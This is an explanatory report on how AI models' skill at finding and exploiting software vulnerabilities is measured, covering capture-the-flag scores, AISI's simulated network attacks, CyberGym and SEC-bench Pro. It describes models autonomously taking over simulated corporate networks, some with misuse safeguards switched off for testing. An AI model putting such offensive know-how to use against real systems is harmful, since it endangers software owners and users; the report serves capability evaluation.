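# Evaluating How Well AI Models Find Security Flaws in Whole Codebases

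## What a security evaluation tests, and what changes with a whole codebase

A security evaluation of an AI model measures how well the model finds, exploits or repairs flaws in software. Governments, AI developers and universities run such evaluations. For years, most of these evaluations used small targets: a puzzle with a planted weakness, a single function taken out of its program, or a flaw that had already been found and described. Language models can now work through an entire repository, which contains a software project's complete source code and history and may hold thousands of files and millions of lines. Before judging any code there, the model has to choose what to examine, often without knowing whether the repository contains a flaw.

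The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has moved toward longer and less tidy tasks in its tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. According to its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI has tracked these capabilities since 2023, first with questions in a chat window, then with prepared hacking challenges, and later with simulated attacks of many steps.

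### Flaws, and the tools for finding them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break a security rule the software should enforce, such as the rule that one user cannot read another's messages. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, gives more than a dozen definitions, most of which describe a weakness that somebody could exploit or trigger. Specialists use "weakness" more generally. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines it as an underlying condition that can lead to vulnerabilities in many products, while a vulnerability is a specific instance in one product. MITRE, a US nonprofit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the public catalogue of these weakness classes. A related list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), identifies individual vulnerabilities, and many CVE records can stem from one CWE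 entry. The public record of a single vulnerability is an advisory, which usually includes a CVE or GitHub (GHSA) identifier, a description, a severity score and the versions affected.

A proof of concept (PoC) is an input that shows a vulnerability exists by triggering it, without necessarily doing harm. An exploit uses the vulnerability to gain unauthorized access or control, which can take much more work than making a program crash. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about when someone finds it. Even after a fix is published, attackers can still use the vulnerability against anyone who has not installed the new version.

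Many of the known security flaws used in AI benchmarks were found by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs until one makes it fail. Some failures are not visible, since a program can write past the end of its allotted memory and keep running. Testers therefore build the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks around risky operations and stops the program with an error report when a check fails. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* detects errors such as reads and writes outside the proper bounds and the use of memory that the program has already released. It typically halves the program's speed. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which runs fuzzers continuously on open-source software, has discovered more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 projects since 2016.

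A sanitizer detects certain errors automatically, and this has shaped what researchers measure. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) points out that several benchmarks cover only memory errors in C and C++. These benchmarks don't test for flaws in access control, login or program logic, such as a missing permission check, which doesn't corrupt memory or cause a crash.

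The system under test is usually an agent, a language model that works in a loop, issuing a command, reading the output and choosing the next command. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Claude Code and OpenHands are two widely used scaffolds. A score measures the model and scaffold together, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues note about their own results.

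### The stages of security work

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes how vulnerabilities are handled in practice, from the perspective of a center that coordinates between researchers and software vendors. After a vulnerability is discovered and reported to the vendor, an analyst there checks the report and ranks it against the others in the queue. The vendor then prepares a fix, the public learns of the problem, and the people who run the software install the fix.

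"Discovery" is too broad a term for measuring a model because it covers searching the code, recognizing that a particular piece is flawed, and confirming that the flaw is real, often with a PoC. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) separates searching from recognizing. It uses "detection" for judging whether code that someone has already selected is vulnerable, and "localization" for choosing which code to select.

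Once a flaw is confirmed, an attacker builds an exploit, while a defender reports the flaw and gets it fixed. These tasks differ in difficulty. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues give the example of a file server that builds file paths from what users type. An attacker needs only one place in the code where this goes wrong, but the defender has to find and repair every such place without disabling downloads, which are the server's purpose.

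Common types of test leave very different shares of this work to the model:

| Type of test | What the model starts with | Search | Recognize | Confirm | Exploit | Report or fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge | A prepared target with a planted weakness | Limited | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Function label | One function | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reproduction task | A repository and a description of a known flaw | Partly | Mostly given | Yes | No | No |
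| Open-ended audit | A repository, sometimes with notes on likely attackers | Yes | Yes | In some designs | Rarely | In some designs |

In a CTF challenge, the model has to recover a hidden string, and the designer guarantees that a weakness exists and that it leads to the string. In a function-labeling test, the model answers yes or no to whether a function is vulnerable. In the main reproduction task of Wang and colleagues, the agent receives the code from before a fix and a description that may give the flaw's type, cause and approximate location. It must produce an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one. They also turn this task into an open-ended search by withholding the description, so the same benchmark can belong in two rows of the table, depending on what the agent is given.

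Some audits end with a list of suspect files, others with a proof of concept. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues require a working fix, and tell the agent only what the system does and what threats it faces.

A test can include a full repository without requiring the model to search it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEC-bench Pro*, object that many reproduction tasks run through a fuzzing harness, a small program that passes raw input to one part of the software. An agent can succeed on these tasks by altering the input bytes, with little need to audit the surrounding codebase.

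### A flaw spread over several files

Open WebUI, a platform for using AI models on one's own machines, lets users save prompts that others can insert into a chat. CVE Program's *Open WebUI vulnerable to Stored DOM XSS via prompts* (2025) describes a cross-site scripting flaw (CWE-79) in this feature. Up to version 0.6.34, when a certain display setting was on, the software placed the text of a saved prompt into the web page without cleaning it first. Someone allowed to create prompts could plant code that could run in the browser of whoever inserted the prompt. The flaw has a severity score of 8.7 out of 10, and version 0.6.35 contains the fix.

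*VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this case because the prompt travels through several components before it reaches the unsafe operation. In the paper's terms, the entry point is where outside data can trigger a flaw, the critical operation is where the flaw takes effect, and the trace is the ordered path between them. A person who read only the code that saves prompts would see it storing text, which is harmless if the page later shows it as plain text. The display code writes formatted content into a page, which is also harmless if an earlier step has cleaned the content. To see the vulnerability, a reader has to know that the same text passes through both places and that nothing cleans it on the way.

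Judging whether a function is vulnerable usually requires evidence from elsewhere in the program, though estimates of how often vary. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that this was true of 99 of 138 functions with real vulnerabilities, or 71.7%. In 60% of those 99 cases, the evidence was inside another function that the examined one calls. In 19%, it was in checks made by a caller, and the rest involved definitions or data from other parts of the code. A language model made these judgments using a summary of each confirmed defect, so the figure is rough. If anything, it may be low, because a model given the answer can more easily read it into the function's code.

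Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) report in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* that more than 90% of functions in the most popular datasets, including those labeled "safe", cannot be judged without seeing the rest of the program. One of their examples is a function that divides by a number its caller supplies. The program crashes if that number is zero, and only the rest of the program can show whether it ever is. Likewise, many "safe" functions would be vulnerable if another part of the program called them differently. In response to this problem, *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) drops the yes-or-no label and grades explanations that state the conditions under which a function would be unsafe.

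### Why searching and recognizing multiply

An invented example shows how much the search can matter. Suppose a model recognizes a certain flaw 90% of the time when someone shows it the right file. Placed in the whole repository, it gets as far as that file in only 20% of its attempts. If it recognizes the flaw equally often in a file it has reached by itself, its chance of success is

0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18,

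or 18%. A test on the preselected file would have scored the same model at 90%.

This imaginary model would gain more from finding the right file more often than from recognizing flaws better. Perfect recognition would raise its score from 18% to 20%, while reaching the right file twice as often would raise it to 36%. If the evaluation also required a working PoC, and the model produced one for half of the flaws it spotted, its original score would fall from 18% to 9%. An audit score alone isn't enough to tell which step limits a model, because one that opens the right file nine times in ten but usually fails to see the flaw could also score 18%.

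The true rate may differ from the product of the separate rates. It would be higher if the files a model finds most easily also have flaws that are easy to spot. It would be lower if the model reads a file less carefully after dozens of others than it would read that file alone.

False alarms also increase with the size of the codebase, and the 18% figure doesn't include them. If the same hypothetical model read 2,000 sound files and wrongly flagged one in a hundred, it would produce 20 false reports and at most one true one. Li and colleagues tested their detector with up to sixteen sound functions for every vulnerable one, because most real code is sound. The imbalance in a typical repository is far greater.

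### Long-horizon work

Searching a repository, following data from file to file and building a PoC can take hundreds of actions, and later actions depend on the results of earlier ones. Researchers call such work long-horizon and measure its length in steps, tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) or hours.

One of AISI's simulated corporate network attacks has 32 steps, and AISI plots the average number of steps a model completes against the tokens it has used. The Decoder reports that AISI estimates human experts would need about 20 hours for the whole attack. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that an expert needs roughly five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. There is no reliable way to convert between expert hours, which describe the size of the task, and tokens, which describe the agent's effort. The number of steps depends on how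 the designer divided the work.

A task on a large codebase can still be short, because an evaluation may limit the time, tokens or commands an agent can use. Priyanshu and colleagues give their agents a full repository but only 15 terminal commands to search it. Lee and colleagues allow 90 minutes, in which some agents use tens of millions of tokens. A low score under the 15-command limit may reflect the limit as much as the agent's skill.

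### What a score can support

A score shows only what share of the test's tasks the agent completed with a particular scaffold, set of instructions and budget. Developers, governments and newspapers generally also want to know how the agent would do on real code, and whether its abilities put anyone at risk.

A high score on a test can be a very poor guide to how well a system finds flaws in real code. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how many times each word appeared in a function, ignoring the code's structure. It scored about as well as state-of-the-art vulnerability detectors on the same datasets, so a high score on those datasets was no evidence that a system could find vulnerabilities. CTF challenges have a milder version of this problem. Their idealized settings often miss the complications of real projects, as Wang and colleagues note. Tests on whole repositories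 of real software avoid some of these problems, but their results still depend on which flaws the designers chose and what counted as a correct answer.

A claim about risk needs facts from outside the model. IEEE, the engineers' association, explains that a vulnerability does harm only when someone is capable of exploiting it and has a way to reach it. The Open WebUI flaw has a severity score near the top of the scale, but an attacker needed permission to create prompts, a second user had to insert the planted one, and the display setting had to be on. In the same CVE Program record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA notes that a proof of concept existed, but marks the attack as not automatable and its technical impact as partial. A benchmark would give a model the same credit for finding this flaw regardless of how many installations had the setting on or how many owners had already updated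 to version 0.6.35.

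## Capture-the-flag challenges, simulated networks and preselected functions

The longest record of AI hacking ability comes from capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. AISI has results for models going back to November 2022, and says that in early 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. The strongest models now solve nearly all the CTF challenges evaluators give them. AISI has therefore added simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack. Academic researchers have mostly tested models on single functions taken from real programs. None of these tests requires a model to search a repository.

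### Capture-the-flag scores

Cybench, an early public benchmark, contains 40 professional-level tasks from four hacking competitions. Its makers picked tasks that were recent in 2024, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scores so close to the maximum on Cybench that the benchmark can no longer separate strong models. OpenAI tests its models on a filtered subset of another collection, NYU CTF Bench, mostly from the hardest tier.

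Scores on these two benchmarks mean different things. A Cybench score is the average success rate of a single attempt, while OpenAI counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. Suppose a model solves a certain challenge in 20% of independent attempts. It scores 20% under the first rule, but under the second its chance of success is

1 − 0.80¹² ≈ 0.93,

or 93%. The higher figure is relevant to an attacker who can retry freely. It says little about how reliable the model is.

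AISI built a suite of 96 tasks that cover finding and exploiting flaws, web attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). It sorts them by the experience a human would need. For comparisons with older models, it uses 70 of the tasks. AISI describes the make-up of this subset in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The scores below for the three easier levels come from The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

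| Level | Typical human solver | Tasks in the 70-task set | Mythos Preview's success rate | Token limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 | About 95% | 2.5 million |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 | About 85% | 2.5 million |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 | About 93% | 50 million |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 | 73% | 50 million |

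No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. Mythos Preview did better on practitioner tasks than on the easier apprentice ones, most likely because AISI allowed it twenty times as many tokens on the practitioner tasks. The 70-task set has so few expert tasks that reliably solving one more raises a model's expert score by 12.5 percentage points.

Later models have come closer to solving every challenge. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 22 narrow challenges. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 20 of them at least once. Its average success rate in vulnerability research and exploitation was 100%, against 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Its average in evasion was much lower, at 52%, and about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

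Irregular also ran both models on FrontierCyber, a suite of 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Nobody planted a weakness in these systems, and the model receives only a security objective. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges, or 38%, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, or 15%. Both models did far worse on these real products than their scores of 100% and 85% would suggest, and the gap between them was wider.

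The search for a flaw can't explain the whole drop. Some FrontierCyber challenges involve a vulnerability that is already known, and real products may be harder to exploit once a flaw is found. Irregular's predictions of difficulty were only a rough guide, since GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges labeled hard but 30% of those labeled medium. Neither model solved any in the top difficulty category.

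### Simulated networks

Even expert CTF challenges test skills one at a time, whereas an attack on a company can require dozens of steps across many machines. The best known of AISI's simulated networks, or cyber ranges, is "The Last Ones", a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to take it over completely, which requires 32 steps.

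In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI later received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to measure such a change precisely. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) is about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. The true rate may have doubled, or changed much less. Counts for the same model can also differ between reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 2 completions in 10 attempts in the results that The Decoder covered, and 3 in 10 in AISI's later post.

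The second network, "Cooling Tower", requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished it. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so its attempts didn't test how well it could attack industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint finished in 3 of 10 attempts, the first completions by any model.

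In any test made of a long chain of steps, one hard step can hide the model's ability at all the later ones. A chain also turns small differences in reliability into large differences in results. If a model had a 95% chance of passing each of 32 steps, with no retries, it would finish the chain 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 98% per step, it would finish 52% of the time. Real agents can go back and retry, so this calculation is only a rough illustration, but it suggests how a modest improvement can look large when the main reported result is the number of full completions.

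Results for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show the same pattern. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and AISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. It finished "The Last Ones" once in 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two best finished in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the gap less to basic security knowledge than to the ability to keep a long operation coherent and recover from setbacks.

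AISI had found earlier open models to be 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. The best of these open models, GLM-5.2, was 4 months behind on the narrow tasks and almost 7 on the networks. If that difference is real, short isolated tasks make the weaker model look better than it is. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has few networks and many narrow tasks. AISI also cannot tell from a stalled attempt whether the model lacked the security skill for that step or had lost track of a long plan.

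AISI says these networks were easy because they had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers had also built in a route to full control for the model to find. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems to which it already had access.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, describes a simulated research company whose network removed some of these advantages. It had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra each took control in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Its median run took 15.4 hours, much longer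 than the five in that headline, and cost $168, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

The models began with network access but no login credentials, and AISI gave them only an objective. They formed hypotheses about the defenses, designed experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier networks. This test therefore avoids the old objection that a model merely follows a path laid out for it.

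Several other objections still apply. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system responded to the attack, and one of Windows' own protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services, which Zorz notes is unlike most organizations.

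Of AISI's published network tests, Zero Energy is the closest to an open search, but it differs from auditing a codebase in two ways. The models explored running machines, which respond to attempted attacks, while a model reading a repository gets no such response unless it builds and runs the software. The models also needed only one working route to succeed, whereas a code auditor wants to find as many of the flaws as possible.

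### Time horizons

AISI also combines its narrow tasks into a single measure, the time horizon. It assigns each task the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Each model then attempts the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI uses the success rates to estimate how long a task can be, in expert time, before the model's chance of success falls below 80%. It estimated a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

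Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute figure applies to self-contained tasks like those in the suite. It isn't a limit on how long the model can work, and it doesn't mean the model succeeds at 80% of everything an expert does in 16 minutes. Models also find some tasks hard that people do quickly, and some easy that take people longer.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is about 5.9-fold growth a year. Results from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI models on a broader range of software work, implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

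Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well above the trend, and the method began to fail. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well after AISI removed the token limit. The evaluator needs some tasks that a model often fails to locate its 80% point. If the model solves everything up to 12 hours, its horizon could be 15 hours or several days.

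With so few long tasks, the estimate for them also depends on which ones were chosen. If two of the six happened to suit language models unusually well, the estimate would be too high. AISI has only a few human timings for these six, so their lengths are uncertain. The earlier trend is more reliable, because the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI recalculated it leaving out one model at a time.

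The token limit has the opposite effect, making all the models look weaker than they are. AISI keeps it because without it success rates are so high that no horizon can be calculated. For work on whole codebases, the tasks themselves are a more serious problem. An expert who needs ten hours for a self-contained puzzle spends them on a target someone has already chosen, so a ten-hour horizon on such puzzles doesn't show that a model can search an unfamiliar repository productively for ten hours.

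### Preselected functions

Academic work on detecting vulnerabilities has mostly focused on single functions. Risse, Liu and Böhme surveyed five years of papers on machine learning for this purpose and found that nine in ten defined the task as deciding whether a given function contains a security flaw. Devign and BigVul are two widely used datasets for this task. Such datasets generally label a function as vulnerable if developers later changed it to fix a vulnerability.

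This format is cheap to run and provides thousands of examples. It also spares the model both the search and the work of collecting evidence from the rest of the program. If more than 90% of functions can't be judged alone, as Risse and colleagues found, that second omission limits what an honest score can be. In a dataset that is half vulnerable and half safe, a careful expert who sees only the functions could settle about 10% of them and would have to guess the rest, for an expected accuracy of

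0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.55,

or 55%. A much higher score is then a warning that a detector may be picking up something other than the flaws. The success of their word-counting classifier showed that the datasets do contain such clues.

The 55% upper limit is too low. An experienced reviewer who can't settle whether a function is vulnerable may still see that it handles memory carelessly, and a guess based on that will be right more than half the time. Such suspicions help a reviewer decide what to read next in a large codebase. But a yes-or-no label doesn't show whether it came from a well-founded suspicion or from a habit of flagging functions that contain certain words.

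Later datasets fix some of the format's problems. PrimeVul removes duplicates and tightens the labels, which helps with errors in the data but doesn't supply the missing context. *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz, Teo and colleagues, 2025) goes further with JitVul, a dataset built from 879 CVE entries covering 91 types of vulnerability. JitVul links each function to the change that introduced the flaw and the change that fixed it, so a model can be tested on the function before and after the repair.

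A model can't easily judge both functions in such a pair correctly from superficial clues, because the two versions may differ by a single check. A model that calls every function vulnerable gets half of the individual answers right but no complete pairs. Random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs right on average.

In JitVul, agents that could look up related functions were better at telling vulnerable code from sound code than language models that answered directly. Both were inconsistent, sometimes misidentifying vulnerabilities and sometimes reading too much into the checks that protect the code. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a weak guide to current ones. The advantage of seeing related code is more likely to last, because evidence of a vulnerability can be in that code. JitVul still starts from a function that the researchers chose.

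A model may miss vulnerabilities even when it has all the source code. The security company XBOW tested Mythos Preview and found that many vulnerabilities arise only from configuration, outside components or interactions between parts that are each secure. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, removing access to the running system hurt the model more than removing the source code, even on benchmarks where the flaw lay entirely in the code. XBOW sells security testing and used its own benchmarks, but the result is consistent with the function-level research.

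### Do small models find what Mythos found?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it cited vulnerabilities the model had found in real software as evidence of a leap in ability. It gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing. The security startup AISLE responded by giving smaller models only the relevant code from each project. Epoch AI reports AISLE's claim that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws.

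The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) took a similar view of Anthropic's claims in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He wrote that the belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities is "just not true", but gave no test results to support this. He also complained that Anthropic had not released its data, and one reader replied that without those data Schneier couldn't rule the claim out either.

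AISLE's result is good evidence about how well models recognize flaws. If a small model can explain what is wrong with a piece of code, recognizing that flaw doesn't require a model like Mythos Preview. But whoever isolated the code already knew where the flaw was, so they could include the functions that matter and leave out thousands that don't. By choosing the code, they did the search and much of the evidence-gathering for the model.

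A test that contains only flawed code also can't measure false alarms. Two models might both recognize a certain flaw 90% of the time, while one also flags 10% of sound code and the other flags 0.5%. They would tie on a test of the isolated flaw, but in a repository with that flaw and 2,000 sound pieces of code, the first would produce about 200 false reports and the second about 10. A maintainer could work through the second model's reports in a reasonable time, but might never reach the real flaw in the first model's.

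AISLE's side can reasonably answer that ordinary software can do some of the searching. A program can divide a repository into pieces, send each piece to a cheap model and have a second step check the reports. A UK government trial in its own cyber defense teams supports this. The strongest results came from models with narrowly defined jobs inside a structured process, and many models at or near the frontier performed comparably at scanning code. However, that comparison didn't cover the small models in AISLE's claim. Dividing up the code also works badly for flaws visible only when distant parts of a program are read together.

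Other evidence suggests that Mythos Preview has some advantage. In XBOW's tests it missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it also had the source code. Epoch AI thinks that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's lead in discovery probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. The large number of flaws that Glasswing companies reported doesn't prove that Mythos Preview has an advantage, because Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to the project, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget.

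A fair comparison would give each model the same whole repositories and the same budget, withhold where the flaws are, and count false reports as well as true ones. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and found that the best models had already saturated every benchmark it knew of for finding vulnerabilities in source code.

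## Reproducing known vulnerabilities in real projects

A test built on known vulnerabilities gives the agent all the files of a real project, and running the program shows whether the agent succeeded. But the designers tell the agent which flaw to trigger. The best known of these tests is CyberGym, which Wang and colleagues built at UC Berkeley. The developers of the Claude, Kimi and GLM models have all reported CyberGym scores.

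Asking agents to discover unknown flaws would have been closer to real security work but much harder to measure. In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues cite advice from fuzzing research to run each test of a discovery tool 30 times, for 24 hours per run. For a benchmark of CyberGym's size, that would take more than a million hours per agent. Reproducing a known flaw gives the agent a fixed target, and software can check the result.

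### How CyberGym builds a task

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, each based on a vulnerability that Google's OSS-Fuzz service found in one of 188 open-source projects, including cURL, OpenSSL and FFmpeg. The flaws were disclosed between January 2017 and April 2025. OSS-Fuzz keeps the input that crashed the program and tries it on each day's new version. When the crash stops, the fix must be among the last day's changes, so Wang and colleagues search those changes for it. This gives them the code before and after the fix, and an input that triggers the flaw.

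The description comes from the message the developers attached to their fix. GPT-4.1 rewrote these messages and filtered out those with too little information. In human checks of 300 tasks, the filter's precision was 96%. Half of the descriptions have 24 words or fewer. One includes the name of a function in an image-processing program and the check it lacks, which is whether a certain block of data is at least five bytes long.

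The agent has to turn such a description into an input that triggers the flaw. The median project has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code, while the median fix changes seven lines in one file. The agent also receives a working copy of the program with a sanitizer built in. It can submit an input, read the output and try again. An input counts only if it crashes the version before the fix and doesn't crash the fixed version.

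A good description of a vulnerability can make the search very short. In the image-processing task, an agent running GPT-4.1 first searched the codebase for the names in the description, which led it directly to the relevant code. The second input it tried crashed the program.

### What each piece of information adds

Wang and colleagues can give the agent more or less help with the same task. They tested GPT-4.1 at four levels, using the OpenHands scaffold:

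| Level | What the agent receives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The code before the fix | 3.5% |
| 1 | The same, plus the description | 9.4% |
| 2 | The same, plus the list of function calls that led to the crash | 13.1% |
| 3 | The same, plus the fix and the fixed code | 17.1% |

Level 1 is the main task, and CyberGym's *Leaderboard* ranks agents on it. GPT-4.1 was almost three times as successful with the description as with the code alone at level 0. However, the level 0 score understates how well the model discovers flaws, because an input that triggers a different flaw will usually crash the fixed version too, and the agent then gets no credit.

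More surprisingly, GPT-4.1 failed 83% of the tasks at level 3, where it could see exactly which lines the developers had changed. Finding the flaw was evidently not the main obstacle. The model still had to build an input that the program would accept and process as far as the flawed code. Its results at level 1 also depended heavily on the length of the input that OSS-Fuzz had saved. The model succeeded on 43.5% of tasks where that input was under 10 bytes, and on 2.7% where it was 100,000 bytes or more. A low CyberGym score from 2025 is therefore weak evidence that a model was bad at searching code.

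### From about 20% to saturation

The best result in the first version of the paper was 11.9%, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 17.9%. On a random sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5 reached 22.0% when set to reason at length and 7.7% with minimal reasoning. According to depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*, Anthropic later reported about 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and attributed the improvement to a better scaffold.

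Scores rose much faster in 2026. The wiki page *CyberGym Benchmark* lists Anthropic's results of 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security requests and is available only to approved defenders. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5.

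Security companies have scored higher with their own systems. TrendAI reports 97.0% for its system as of August 2026, ahead of 93.2% for one from the Chinese company Sangfor.

These scores don't all measure the same thing. The leaderboard allows several attempts at each task and counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. In their main comparison of models in 2025, Wang and colleagues gave each agent at most 100 steps per task, and a full run without extended reasoning cost about $3,000, or $2 a task. More attempts can raise a score substantially. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four scaffolds, the best solved 9.4% of the tasks, but the four together solved 18.4%. Still, a doubling like this would explain only part of a rise from about 20% to more than 80%.

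CyberGym can no longer reliably separate the strongest systems. A score of 85.6% leaves about 217 tasks unsolved, and 97.0% leaves about 45. The human checks suggest that 4% of the descriptions that passed the filter are too vague, which would be about 60 tasks. The remaining differences between the leaders could therefore come from badly described tasks as much as from ability. OpenAI also appears to have stopped using CyberGym, which is missing from the table of cybersecurity results in *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement from September.

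### New flaws found along the way

Some of the agents' inputs failed the test because they crashed the fixed version too. Wang and colleagues collected 759 such inputs from 60 projects and tried them on the latest version of each program, where 35 still caused a crash. They removed duplicates, traced the causes by hand, and identified nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, which had been in the code for at least 969 days on average.

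Other inputs revealed 18 incomplete patches, in 15 projects, where the developers had not fully repaired the original flaw. One of these flaws was still present in its project's latest version. For these tasks, Wang and colleagues replaced the "fixed" version with the first version that fully repaired the flaw.

Agents then ran a separate search for unknown flaws. They received the latest code of 431 projects, with no description, and could look for anything that would cause a crash. GPT-4.1 triggered 16 crashes that revealed 7 distinct zero-days, and GPT-5 triggered 56 that revealed 22. Both models found four of the same flaws, so the search added 25 zero-days to the first nine, for a total of 34. Maintainers had fixed 10 of the 34 when the paper came out.

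Wang and colleagues argue that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability because GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 both on the benchmark and in the search for zero-days. Comparing two models is weak evidence for this, since two unrelated tests would rank a pair of models the same way half the time. The zero-days better support the narrower claim that models from 2025 can find flaws OSS-Fuzz missed, since OSS-Fuzz already covered all 431 projects. Nobody knows how many flaws the models also missed.

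### The case for a harder test

Lee and colleagues object that benchmarks like CyberGym make the search too easy. A vulnerability description can name the flawed function, which an engineer looking for an unknown flaw would have to find. They see the fuzzing harness as another shortcut. They also point out that existing benchmarks mostly test ordinary applications and libraries, which are far smaller than a browser or an operating system.

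CyberGym's results support the point about descriptions, at least for GPT-4.1. But researchers also reproduce flaws from short descriptions in practice. Wang and colleagues note that public vulnerability records often have no working proof of concept, so researchers who want one must build it from the text. A test of that task should include the description, but including it becomes a problem when someone cites a CyberGym score as evidence that a model can discover flaws by itself.

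Lee and colleagues propose SEC-bench Pro as an alternative. It has 344 known vulnerabilities in three projects, each with millions of lines of code. There are 103 in V8 and 104 in SpiderMonkey, the engines that run JavaScript in Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox. The other 137 are in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Google considered many of the flaws serious. It had paid $1.54 million in rewards for 86 of those in V8, an average of almost $18,000 each.

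Each task in Lee and colleagues' benchmark requires a public report of a flaw, an input that triggers it, and the fix. Coding agents use the report to reconstruct the old version of the software. The task enters the benchmark only if the input causes the expected failure in the old version but not after the fix. This excludes flaws that nobody has demonstrated and flaws that cause no detectable failure.

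The agent receives the source code of the vulnerable version and a short set of facts:

- which source files or folders to examine
- the type of vulnerability, such as the use of memory that the program has already released
- the kind of error that a successful input should produce
- a way to run its input and see the result

The model doesn't receive the known input, a description of the cause, or the exact place where the code goes wrong. The instructions also forbid fuzzing, because Lee and colleagues want success to depend on reading and understanding the code. Each attempt is limited to 90 minutes.

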